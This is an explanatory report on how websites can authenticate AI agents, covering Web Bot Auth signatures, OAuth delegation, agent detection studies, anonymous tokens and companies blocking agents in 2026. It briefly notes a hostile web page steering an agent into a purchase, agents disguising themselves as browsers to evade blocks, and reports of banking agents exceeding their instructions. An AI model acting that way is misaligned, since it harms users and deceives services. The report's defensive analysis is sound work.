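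However, the model doesn't explain why so many senders adopted these protocols before anyone refused missing proof. Most routes now have a ROA, although networks accept routes without one, and HTTPS was spreading quickly before Chrome labelled every HTTP page. The model needs another term, B, for what a sender gains from signing even if nobody requires it. A sender then signs when rV + B > C. With ROAs and HTTPS, B includes protection against attackers. For an agent operator, it might be fewer CAPTCHAs. If B were 1.5 in the earlier example, r* would fall from 4% to 1%.

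Senders also respond to what they expect. Google announced both its HTTPS label and its mail rules in advance, so some senders adopted the protocols while r was still close to zero. Ozment and Schechter leave expectations out of their model, but they discuss earlier work on them by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner. Farrell and Saloner found that similar, fully informed firms would always switch to a better standard, even from one already in wide use, and attributed delay to incomplete information. If that is right, a believable deadline can partly substitute for a high signing share.

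The timing of refusal is harder to test because nobody has measured H or L for any of these receivers, so one can choose values afterwards to fit almost any date. Chrome introduced its prompt for everyone about six years after HTTPS adoption levelled off. Its threshold may have been above 95%, or Google may have delayed for reasons outside the model.

All three protocols also became widespread, so the sample is biased toward success. IPv6 was still far from replacing IPv4 in 2017, twenty-one years after the publication date Thaler gives. Websites and internet providers gained little by adding IPv6, because everyone they wanted to reach already used IPv4. A receiver that refused IPv4 connections would have cut itself off from nearly everybody.

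Finally, the model treats signing as a yes-or-no choice, but many senders do the least that receivers will accept, as the many DMARC policies of "none" show. Agent operators could do the same if services required agents to prove they had their users' permission. An operator could ask each user at sign-up to let the agent do anything on any service, and an airline that checked only whether a grant existed would accept that blanket permission.

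## What a signed agent request proves

To turn away an agent that has a blanket permission, an airline would need to see from the agent's request what the traveller allowed. Web Bot Auth only lets the airline attribute the request to a web address, so other protocols have to supply that information.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the traveller's assistant asks airline.example to move her booking to Thursday for a $120 fee. The operator, at assistant.example, has published its public key on its website. The steps below follow the draft that Meunier and Major submitted on 1 September 2026, when the IETF's working group adopted it. Before sending the request, the operator's software adds three headers, which are lines of information sent with a web request.

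| Header | Content in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | https://assistant.example | Where to find the public key |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts, the creation and expiry times, a fingerprint of the key, and the tag "web-bot-auth" | How to check the signature |
| Signature | A string of characters | The signature itself |

The software copies the parts of the request to be signed and the settings from Signature-Input into a short text, then signs that text with the private key. The text must include the Signature-Agent entry and either the airline's hostname or the full address of the page. A hotel's server would therefore reject the same signature, and changing the operator's address would make the signature invalid. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

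The airline's server then does the following:

1. It reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches a list of public keys from a fixed location on assistant.example, over HTTPS. It can keep a copy for later requests.
2. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches the one in Signature-Input.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature and the expiry time.
4. If everything matches, it attributes the request to the address where it found the key.

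A fraudster can write https://assistant.example in his own request, but his key isn't on that site's list. The server must store each key together with the address it came from. If it stored keys by fingerprint alone, the fraudster could first send a request under his own address, so that the server saved his key, and then use that key to sign requests in the assistant's name. The server would find the key in its memory and never check the assistant's website.

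The airline can then log the address, limit requests from it, or allow or block it altogether. Websites now do this with IP addresses and with the user agent, a line of text that a program sends to identify itself. Both are poor identifiers, because cloud companies reassign IP addresses among their customers and anyone can copy a user agent. Google's Gary Illyes says faking the company's search crawler takes 30 seconds (Rijo, 2026, *Faking Googlebot takes 30 seconds, Google's Gary Illyes says*). A Web Bot Auth address is harder to fake, and it stays the same when the operator replaces its keys.

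### What the signature leaves open

The airline still doesn't know who runs the agent. It knows only that the server at assistant.example published the key. It relies on HTTPS for that, so an attacker who obtained a false certificate for the domain could publish his own keys. An attacker could also register a lookalike domain, such as assistent.example, and have an agent sign its requests correctly. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

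The address may also belong to a platform that many operators share. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic with a single service key, although it plans to introduce keys for individual customers. An airline that received a fraudulent request signed with the shared key would know that it came through Amazon but not which customer sent it, and blocking the address would block every customer who uses it.

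The draft allows a request to carry two signatures. In its example, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature covering the agent's. The website can then see that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed. Meunier and Major warn that this doesn't show that the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

A minimal signature that names only the airline's hostname and the operator's address remains valid for any page and any content sent to that hostname until it expires. Someone who sees the assistant's request for a timetable could copy its three signature headers onto a request to change a booking. HTTPS hides the headers from people on the same network, but a carelessly kept log file or a compromised intermediary could expose them. The copied headers wouldn't log the thief into the traveller's account, but they would get him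 past a rule that admits only signed agents. Such rules would therefore give people a reason to steal signatures.

Operators can make the signature more specific by having it cover the page address and the type of request. But the new date and the fee are in the body of the request, which the signature covers only if the operator also computes and signs a digest of it. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests have no body, and because software would have to hold each body in memory before sending it. An airline that wanted evidence of the exact change would have to require the digest.

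Servers can also demand a nonce, a value that can be used only once. They then have to record every nonce across all their machines, which is awkward for a large site. Rijo reports that Cloudflare doesn't check for repeated nonces, so it advises operators to let signatures expire after about a minute.

Stolen keys are a bigger problem, because the thief can keep signing new requests after the old ones expire. The operator can remove the key from its website, but servers will keep accepting it until they refresh their copies of the key list. In the draft's sample response, servers may keep a copy for a day. The draft provides no way to revoke a key sooner or to warn the servers that hold it. A content delivery network could block a compromised key for all its customers, as browser makers did with eMudhra's, but sites that check signatures themselves would have to discover the compromise on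 their own.

### Adding the traveller's permission

Services already use OAuth, a standard from 2012, to let one company's software act in a customer's account at another. The assistant would send the traveller to the airline's login page, where she would review and approve the permissions it requests. The airline would then issue an access token, a string that the assistant attaches to its requests. She would never give the assistant her password, which would meet one of United's objections. The airline also wouldn't have to rely on the operator to report what she allowed, because it would have recorded the grant itself.

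Most OAuth permissions are broad. A token that permits the assistant to "change bookings" would also let it buy the $2,400 business-class seat. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, can specify narrower limits, such as one change to one booking for at most $150. Each service has to define and enforce those limits, and an airline's format can differ from a hotel's.

Ordinary access tokens also work for whoever holds them. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (2026) proposes tying a token to a key held by the software that received it, so that a thief would need both. It uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, so one mechanism might serve both purposes. It is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF, and an existing standard, DPoP, already ties tokens to keys in a different way.

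The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives AI applications a common way to use other companies' tools and data. An airline could offer "change a booking" as a tool. Under MCP's authorization rules, which build on OAuth, the airline's server directs the assistant to where it can get a token and must refuse tokens issued for another service. But the 2025 versions of MCP left authorization optional. Potaroo's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* still listed OAuth 2.1, the revision these rules rely on, as a draft in 2026.

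Developers using OAuth traditionally register their software with every service it will use, which is impractical for an assistant that might contact any hotel. The IETF's OAuth group is working on an alternative called a Client ID Metadata Document. It describes the software, and its web address serves as the software's identifier, so a hotel can look up the description the first time the assistant makes contact. Meunier and Major's draft accepts the same document as a place to publish signing keys.

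The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026) also includes the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. This would let an employer's login system confirm an employee's identity to other services, so her agent could get tokens from them without asking her to approve each one. It suits a company travel department better than a private customer. Another IETF group is finishing credentials that identify a piece of software and tie a key to it, but its members still had detailed comments to settle at the same meeting, according to IETF notes. Because those credentials identify only the software, a service would need other evidence of the user's permission.

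*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and co-authors, 2025) proposes credentials designed for agents from the start. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, with three linked tokens, one each for identifying the user, identifying the agent, and recording what the user has delegated to the agent. The paper also suggests translating plain-language instructions into precise access rules that people can audit. That translation would be the hard part in the traveller's case, because the traveller said "no more than $150 on the change" and may not have thought about whether a worse seat is acceptable.

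Industry groups have started similar projects. In April 2026, developers presented MCP Identity, a proposed framework for agent identity and delegation, to a community group at the web standards body W3C, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026). *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition on 5 November and plans to take its work to standards bodies, but hasn't named the members. For now, Cloudflare offers websites a Hashed User ID, which lets them act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent.

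The table compares what the airline could learn from each credential when it receives the request to move the flight for $120.

| Credential | What the airline learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Web Bot Auth signature | A key published at assistant.example signed a request to this airline | Whether the signature was made for this change |
| Signature that also covers the page, request type and body | The key holder signed this exact change | Whether the traveller allowed it |
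| Hashed User ID | Which of the agent's user accounts is involved, under a pseudonym | What that user allowed |
| OAuth token to "change bookings" | The traveller let the assistant change her bookings | Whether she accepts this fee, and whether somebody stole the token |
| OAuth token with detailed limits, tied to a key | She allowed one change for up to $150, and the key holder sent the request | Whether she would want this particular flight |
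| South and co-authors' three tokens | Who the user and agent are, and the limits she set | Whether it can trust the tokens' issuers |

None of these credentials would show that the assistant had misunderstood her and picked the wrong Thursday. A hostile web page could also steer it into a bad purchase within its limits. Loosemore therefore adds a third check to the two on sender and permission, in which the service sets its own limits and asks the person again before anything unusual or irreversible.

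More informative credentials also make people easier to track. Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person. Cloudflare has begun to offer users a permanent web address that identifies them to merchants' software whichever agent they use, although they can remain pseudonymous (Fortune, 2026). *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets websites admit agents and limit their requests without linking any request to a particular sender. That anonymity might suit a news site that only wants to limit traffic, but it is of little use to an airline changing a named passenger's booking.

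### Who signs and who checks

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six gave browser names like Chrome's and used home or local internet connections, so their traffic resembled a person's.

A few large companies have since begun to sign requests. Google published guidance on verifying its agent in May 2026. According to Rijo's explainer, Google described its signatures as experimental, signed only some requests, and advised websites to keep checking IP addresses by default. At the end of October it still signed only some requests. Meta seems to have started around 12 October with its personal agent, Muse, and one of its crawlers. It made no announcement, and the evidence comes from Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot-detection company. He saw a "relatively small number" of signed requests (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's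 Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*) and says websites still need other ways to detect the rest.

More companies can check signatures than require them. Cloudflare validates them across its network, and 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, according to a count cited in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026). Akamai also checks signatures before requests reach its customers' servers, and each customer decides whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the traffic. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support, and Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agent purchases on the same kind of signature (a later section covers these). With this support, websites can choose to treat signed agents differently. Unsigned agents are unaffected until a website or its content delivery network makes a rule against them.

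No company or researcher appears to have published the share of agent requests across the web that are signed, which the earlier model calls s. It is probably small, since Google and Meta sign only part of their traffic and most agents in the index signed nothing. But it could rise quickly if a few operators account for most agent traffic, as a few senders do for email, and they start signing everything. An airline can count the valid signatures it receives, but to calculate its own share it also needs to know how many unsigned requests come from agents.

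### Is it ready to become a requirement?

Web Bot Auth has some of the advantages that made it easy to require HTTPS and DMARC, such as low cost and help from intermediaries, but it is less settled.

Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts on 15 May 2025, and by July Cloudflare was using the signatures in its programme for verified bots. In October the IETF formed a working group to let automated clients prove that they belong to a particular company or product, according to its *WG Action*. At the group's November meeting in Montréal, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted to define the problem and the use cases before discussing the drafts, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Campbell suggested that mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate when it opens the connection, would take fewer resources. The group did not adopt a draft until September 2026.

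The Signature-Agent header used to contain a single address and now contains a labelled list. Meunier and Major note that some operators still send the old form, which servers may accept but don't have to. Large receivers can require an unfinished standard, as Google and Yahoo did with DMARC, but DMARC's specification had been public since 2015 and senders could rely on their records continuing to work. An airline that refused agents over a header whose format had changed within the past year would turn away some that were trying to comply.

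An operator can create a key pair for free, without a certificate from any authority, and sign requests with free software available in several programming languages. The main difficulty is probably keeping the private key safe on every machine that sends requests. That is manageable in the operator's own data centre but much harder when the agent runs on the traveller's laptop. If the operator shipped its private key with the program, anyone could extract it. The operator would have to route requests through its own servers or give each copy a separate key, and separate keys could make individual users easy to track.

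Developers who rent browsers from a platform may not have to handle signing themselves. Amazon signs requests for its customers, much as hosting companies installed certificates for small websites. Browserbase, which also runs browsers for agents, compares the signature to a passport, since its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it.

Getting websites to accept the signature is the least automatic part. Browsers open an unknown website without a warning if it has a free certificate, but the airline learns very little when a valid signature comes from an unknown address, so it will want a list of vetted addresses. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* classes an agent as a "signed agent" if users direct it, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and it follows Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that operators must apply and reach a minimum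 volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes inactive entries. Agent Community accepts that this works as quality control for paying customers, but calls it gatekeeping for the wider web.

If a service accepts a valid signature from any address, a fraudster can keep creating new addresses, as spammers do with domains. If it accepts only listed addresses, it may refuse a small operator that signs every request correctly. Cloudflare proposed a common format for such lists in October 2025 so that websites wouldn't all have to depend on one company's list, but somebody would still have to decide who belongs on them.

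Services are further from being able to demand proof of the user's permission from every agent. OAuth is mature, but each service has to set it up and define its own permissions, and many of the additions for agents are still drafts. In early 2026, NIST proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to software agents. An airline that offers an OAuth interface can already require its own tokens there. It can't expect a token from an assistant that clicks through its ordinary website in the traveller's session, because that assistant has never asked for one. Services would probably have to start by requiring proof of permission on interfaces built for software, and agents could avoid the requirement for as long as the ordinary website still let them in.

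## Telling an unsigned agent from a person

To stop agents from using its ordinary website without proof of permission, the airline would have to tell unsigned agents from human customers. An unsigned request to change a booking may come from the traveller, who has nothing to sign with, or from her AI assistant, which would be required to sign. Mailbox providers, browsers and networks never faced this problem, because they can detect a missing proof directly.

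Meunier and Major warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature. They add that their Web Bot Auth draft gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. Each website decides how to handle those requests, as it did before the protocol existed. An airline may still refuse unsigned agents, but it needs other evidence that a request comes from an agent.

### Three channels

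How much evidence the airline has depends on how the agent connects. On an interface that only software uses, such as an MCP server, the airline can refuse every request that lacks a valid signature or token. No passenger books flights that way by hand, so the rule turns away no people and works as simply as it does for email. But the airline has to keep this interface separate from the one its own website and app use in the background.

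In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni describe a mixed case called WebMCP, which lets a website offer agents ready-made actions through the browser. These actions run inside the page and use the customer's existing login. An agent can avoid signing by ignoring them and clicking the page's buttons instead.

Agents hosted in an operator's cloud are often recognisable because they tend to run in uniform environments that differ from a customer's laptop, and many connect from data centres. Fayolle and colleagues found them generally the easiest agents to detect, and could identify one of them perfectly from the way it opened an encrypted connection. The airline can require proof from the cloud agents it recognises. But this rule would miss some agents that connect through home internet, and it would wrongly apply to some people who connect through data centres because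 they use a VPN or their employer's security service.

Agents that run in the traveller's own browser or on her phone are much harder to recognise, because they share her connection, device and login. Loosemore calls detectability a "design uncertainty" and advises services not to rely on detecting agents. A single visit may also involve both a person and an agent. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that sessions on Cloudflare's network often shift from human to agent and back, as when a customer browses a shop and leaves the checkout to an assistant. The airline can't reliably apply a rule against missing proof to agents on the traveller's own device, and operators also find it hardest to keep a signing key safe for these agents.

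### How well detection works

Defences that websites already use miss many agents. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, some agents got past all the common defences tried, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of seven agents. That agent appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the tools probably blocked it because it identified itself. Neither team tested Cloudflare's paid bot management.

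Agents are hard to detect partly because most detectors sort visitors into humans and bots, and agents resemble both. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such classifiers. Three passed between 30% and 39% of agent sessions as human, while the fourth caught every agent session. When the researchers added "agent" as a separate category, their classifiers missed no agent sessions. Wang and colleagues also reached near-perfect results with a classifier based on how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse. Fayolle and colleagues classified 99.3% of visits correctly by combining network and browser signals.

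These laboratory results probably overstate what an airline could achieve. Choudhary and colleagues took their human data from people solving CAPTCHAs, while their agents filled in forms and read web pages, so the classifiers may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart. Wang and colleagues tested a classifier on unfamiliar tasks and measured its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Using behaviour alone, the score fell from almost 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser characteristics kept it above 0.93. The combined classifier also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, so it would be less accurate on a visitor's first request.

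The agents in these studies mostly did not try hard to avoid detection. Fayolle and colleagues found that features advertised as making agents stealthy often made them easier to spot. But they expect agents and detectors to keep adapting to each other, as do Wang and colleagues.

There is even less evidence on how often detectors mistake people for agents. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), four classifiers each recognised every human visit in the test, but there were only 24, from a study with twelve participants. Even if the visits were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 12% of people would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes in 24 visits. Wang and colleagues had a larger sample of 56 people, but all were undergraduates at one university. Somebody who navigates with a screen reader or types with one hand may look quite different to a detector.

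*FP-Inconsistent* (2024), a study of bots that disguise their browsers, reports a low rate of false alarms on real users and finds that privacy tools can cause them. It suggests giving suspected bots a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. This reduces the harm to people who are wrongly flagged, but Mozilla (2026) says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than humans.

The mistakes may also affect some people much more than others. Internet providers often put many customers behind one address, sometimes hundreds or even thousands, according to Giotsas and Fayed in *One IP address, many users*. Giotsas (2025) reported that, on Cloudflare's network, these shared addresses were three times as likely to face rate limits as others, although their traffic looked no more automated. Shared addresses make up the largest share of addresses in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia.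 An agent detector that relies on address reputation could repeat this pattern, although rate limiting is not itself agent detection.

### The model with detection errors

The earlier model assumed that the airline recognises every unsigned agent and never mistakes a person for one. Now suppose that it recognises only a share d of unsigned agents, and wrongly refuses a share f of its human business, which is worth U. Refusal then avoids harm of only dH. It costs dL(1 − s) in legitimate agent business and fU in human business, so it pays when

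dH > dL(1 − s) + fU.

Suppose a service has H = 60 and L = 100, and half of its legitimate agent business arrives signed (s = 0.5). If it can tell unsigned agents from people perfectly, refusing unsigned agents avoids 60 in harm and loses 50 in business, so the service gains by refusing them. If it recognises only 60% of unsigned agents and wrongly refuses 1% of its human business, which is worth 1,000, refusal avoids 36 in harm but loses 40 in business (30 from agents and 10 from people). The service then does better to keep accepting unsigned requests.

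| Recognition | Harm avoided | Agent business lost | Human business lost | Does refusal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (d = 1, f = 0) | 60 | 50 | 0 | Yes |
| d = 0.6, f = 1% | 36 | 30 | 10 | No |
| d = 0.6, f = 0.5% | 36 | 30 | 5 | Yes |
| d = 0.9, f = 1% | 54 | 45 | 10 | No |

A 1% error rate matters this much because the service earns ten times as much from people as from agents. Halving the errors makes refusal pay, while raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% does not. Dividing the condition by d shows why:

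H > L(1 − s) + (f/d)U.

A higher detection rate (d) helps only because the service catches more agents for each person it wrongly refuses. Lee and Elmore explain that Cloudflare labels some requests "definitely automated" and others "likely automated". A service could refuse only the definite cases, which would lower both d and the rate at which it wrongly refuses people (f). That would be an improvement if f fell by a larger proportion than d.

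At d = 0.6, the service in the example can afford to lose at most 0.6% of its human business. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's error rate is below 0.6%, a researcher would need about 500 independent human visits without a mistake. A large website could collect that many, but *Proof-of-Agentness* had only 24. The result would hold only until agents or browsers changed.

Errors also raise the signing share at which refusal becomes worthwhile, in this case from 40% to about 57%. For some services, no signing share is high enough. The airline in the earlier example avoided harm of only 5 and would have refused once operators signed 95% of its legitimate agent business. With the same detector and human business worth 1,000, refusal would avoid harm of 3 and lose 10 from people, even if every legitimate agent signed. The error rate would have to be below 0.3% for refusal to be worthwhile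 at any signing share.

The formula probably overstates the case for refusal by applying the same detection rate to harmful and legitimate agents, since fraudsters have more reason to hide. If the service recognised 80% of legitimate unsigned agents but only 40% of harmful ones, it would avoid harm of 24 and lose 50. But the formula overstates the loss from turning people away, since those who get a warning or a puzzle may try again, and the service loses only those who give up. It also counts only the service's losses. If a passenger can't change her flight because she uses a screen reader, the harm to her may hardly show in the airline's accounts.

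Imperfect detection weakens the pressure on operators too. An operator that doesn't sign loses access only when a service recognises its agents, so its threshold for signing rises from C/V to C/(dV), where d is the probability of recognition. In the earlier example, with C = 2 and V = 50, the threshold was 4% of the operator's access. It rises to about 7% at d = 0.6 and to 40% at d = 0.1, which might be more realistic for agents in the user's own browser. The pressure may be somewhat stronger than this, because few people would keep an assistant that failed unpredictably on even one booking in ten.

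Signing can also hurt an operator if services use the signature to block agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refused agents that declared themselves as AI, and that most of these refusals stopped when the agent presented itself as a browser.

### Asking people for proof as well

A service could avoid having to tell unsigned agents from people by requiring proof from everyone. Agents would sign their requests, and people would provide another form of proof. A request with neither would lack required proof, as an unauthenticated email does.

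Nearly everyone would need the proof before the service could insist on it. If a share p of human business comes with proof, refusal benefits the service when H > L(1 − s) + U(1 − p). With the same numbers as before, p has to exceed 99%, or 94% if every legitimate agent signed. Chrome waited for a similar level of HTTPS adoption before asking users' permission to open unencrypted sites. Browser makers could supply the proof to most people through an update, so such levels are conceivable, but the form of the proof would then matter a great deal.

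With device attestation, the hardware certifies which software a device is running. Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal would have let websites check a visitor's browser, operating system and device this way. Mozilla argues that users would have lost control to the company that decides which systems to certify and the websites that decide which ones to accept. If websites had admitted only browsers on an approved list, competing with a new browser would have been virtually impossible. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023. Mozilla has an interest in the matter because its own browser depends on websites staying open to smaller competitors, but anyone with an old phone or an unusual operating system would have one too.

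Apple has used a gentler version since 2022. Its Private Access Tokens give a device a limited supply of single-use tokens, which websites can check without linking the person's visits. Mozilla credits Apple with protecting privacy and showing that such limits work, but objects that the tokens still require the manufacturer to control the device. If websites generally required them, people would have to buy expensive hardware from a few companies to use the web.

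Attestation can show that the traveller has an approved browser on an approved phone, but the airline wants to know whether a person or an agent is making the request. An assistant working inside that browser would presumably pass the same check.

### Anonymous tokens

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are meant to provide the benefits of such tokens without tying them to hardware. Cloudflare announced the project on 22 June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla's design is based on the observation that bots do harm mainly by acting at a scale no person could match. A website can limit that harm by requiring each visitor to use something that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a long-standing account.

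Suppose the traveller subscribes to a VPN service that takes part. The process would then run as follows:

1. The VPN service gives her browser a batch of anonymous endorsements.
2. When she visits the airline, her browser exchanges one of them for a credential. The airline learns that a company it trusts has vouched for her, but not which company.
3. Her browser presents the credential on later visits. The airline can raise or lower a hidden balance in it depending on her behaviour, and refuse to renew it if she abuses the site. It never sees the balance and can't use the credential to link her visits.

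Someone who wanted to flood the airline with requests would need many subscriptions. Visitors without any endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account, as they can now.

With PACT, the airline would not know whether a person or an agent sent the request. The traveller's assistant could carry her credential, leaving her accountable for its behaviour, or the operator could vouch for its own agents. Mozilla sees an advantage in not distinguishing agents from people, because websites could set rules for agents without having to detect them. Galilee and colleagues, who work on Cloudflare's tools for agents, stress that a site that blocks an agent also blocks the customer behind it. But limiting the number of requests doesn't prevent a single bad one, such as the assistant buying a $2,400 business-class seat by mistake, and a credential in good standing doesn't show that the traveller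 allowed the purchase.

The design is also unfinished. In June 2026, Mozilla wrote that it still needed rigorous privacy and security analysis, and that draft specifications were yet to come. Because the airline can't see who vouched for a visitor, it has to give all newcomers the access it would give someone vouched for by the least reliable company on its list. It might therefore trust only a few famous companies, which would become new gatekeepers. Mozilla proposes to let websites measure the quality of each company's endorsements in aggregate, without identifying anyone.

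The objection that applies most widely comes from Cloudflare, one of the project's backers. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) concedes that if visitors have a way to prove things about themselves, websites can start to require that proof. Websites that begin by asking for a solved CAPTCHA could later require a certified device, which would exclude people with older ones, or an Apple or Google account. Cloudflare replies that such barriers already exist, since websites block shared connections, demand logins and collect technical details that identify people without their knowledge. It adds that a person can at least see a request for a token and refuse it. As a test for when to stop, it proposes that anyone, anywhere, must be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still access the web.

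The reply is somewhat persuasive for a news site that would otherwise demand an email address. It is less persuasive as a case for refusing everyone without a token, because the people websites treat worst today may also be the least likely to have one. Cloudflare also sells bot protection and might gain from a system its customers rely on.

### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood schemes aim more directly at the distinction the airline wants to draw. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes anonymous credentials that show the holder is a real person without revealing which one. The proposal relies on the fact that, when it appeared, AI systems could not pass for a human offline or break strong cryptography. An issuer might, for example, require people to appear in person and give each of them one credential.

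The paper acknowledges that privacy advocates have criticised the idea. People would have to trust the issuer to keep its enrolment records safe and to enrol everyone fairly. Anyone who couldn't reach an office or lacked the right papers might lose access to services that required the credential. Anonymity addresses the concern that websites could track people, but an issuer could still refuse to enrol them.

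Even a perfect scheme would not stop the traveller from letting her assistant use her credential. The airline would then know only that the request was made by or for a person, which it could already infer from her login. To know that she was present, it would need a sign from her at the moment of the request.

The confirmation step that Loosemore recommends could supply that sign. An airline could ask for the traveller's fingerprint or face on her phone before any change that costs more than $100, whoever or whatever had filled in the form, so it wouldn't need to recognise agents. This would slightly inconvenience every passenger, which is tolerable for rare and expensive actions but not for looking up a timetable. If the airline waived the confirmation for signed requests with a grant that covered the exact change, operators would have a reason to sign requests and supply grants, though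 unsigned agents could still get through with the traveller's help.

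## Which websites refuse agents now, and on what grounds

Even with the traveller's help, an unsigned agent cannot get through to a service that refuses to deal with agents at all, as several large companies did in the autumn of 2026. The Verge reported on 17 October that websites were blocking Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and the agent from Instinct, which are assistants that carry out tasks on other companies' sites. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) reprints much of the article. The companies that gave reasons cited security, the lack of an agreement, or their own site rules. As reported, none of them offers to admit an agent because it signs its requests.

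### Banks, airlines and shops

Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on the bank's 13 October earnings call that it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. Faridi (2026), in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*, describes a slightly narrower position from the same call, that the bank won't let in just any external agent. It might therefore still admit agents it has approved.

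The bank's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said some agents move money by using the customer's own login and reading the bank's pages off the screen, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article. He called this unsafe and said the bank tries to block it. An access token issued by the bank might meet his objection, but a signature alone wouldn't, because an operator can sign every request and still use the customer's password.

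A signature would also not stop agents from going beyond their instructions. Axios reported that some agents had accessed bank accounts and seemed to exceed their instructions, although Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

Charles Schwab has confirmed that it blocks agents from accounts for security reasons. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes similar restrictions at other large banks. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) names Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley, and adds that some of the banks now blocking agents are helping to design official access for Meta's agents. If so, those banks probably object more to agents logging in with a customer's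 password than to agents in general.

Reports differ on whether Delta Air Lines blocks AI agents. The Verge wrote that Delta was preventing agents from booking tickets. According to InternetUA, Delta said it had no integration for bookings by outside agents but did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking any.

| Company | Which agents it refuses | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents on customer accounts, perhaps with room for approved ones | Security, especially shared passwords |
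| Charles Schwab | Agents on customer accounts | Security |
| Delta | Agents that book tickets for users | No integration for outside agents |
| Yelp | Agents that don't pay for its data licensing programme | Licensing |
| Amazon | Muse, and reportedly Grok, Dots and Instinct's agent | Site policies |
| eBay | Agents that buy for users without eBay's authorization | Site rules |
| United | Agents without its written permission | Security and unintended purchases |

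Schwab reportedly refuses all agents. Yelp, eBay and United refuse agents that have no agreement with them, and JPMorgan may do the same. Amazon is harder to classify because it told Meta that Muse's "continued access" violates its policies, but the evidence about the other assistants comes from their users.

Some apparent refusals are accidents. Users reported that their agents no longer worked on Cars.com and Amtrak, but a user can't easily tell a new policy from a stricter bot filter. Meta's assistant, Muse, ran into checks to verify that visitors were human at Walmart, even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners. Walmart said it had not designed those checks to block the assistant.

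### What each kind of refusal encourages

A ban on all agents, like United's, gives operators no reason to sign their requests. They can only give up the task, disguise the agent, or negotiate.

These refusals can encourage signing indirectly when they lead to negotiated access. After Amazon blocked Muse, Meta made arrangements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and others that let Muse shop on their sites. A shop that has agreed to admit an agent still has to recognise it, which Walmart's filters failed to do. A signature solves that problem. Meta seems to have begun signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, six days after TechCrunch reported the problem at Walmart. It may have done so in response, but that is a guess based on the timing.

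Refusing agents without an agreement can therefore give an operator that has one a reason to sign its requests. It gives no such reason to an operator that can't get an agreement, and small operators are the least likely to get one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each operator values ten services equally, and an agreement with each service costs 1. A large operator that gains 50 from full access gains 5 from each service, so it makes all ten agreements. A small operator that gains 5 in total gains only 0.5 from each, so it makes none. If the ten services accepted any valid signature instead, and signing had a single cost of 2, the small operator would pay 2 for access worth 5. Separate agreements favour operators with many users much more than an open rule on signatures would.

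An open standard might also make agreements easier to reach. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a machine-written summary of TechCrunch's article, mentions that Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun developing one for communication between agents and businesses. Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents.

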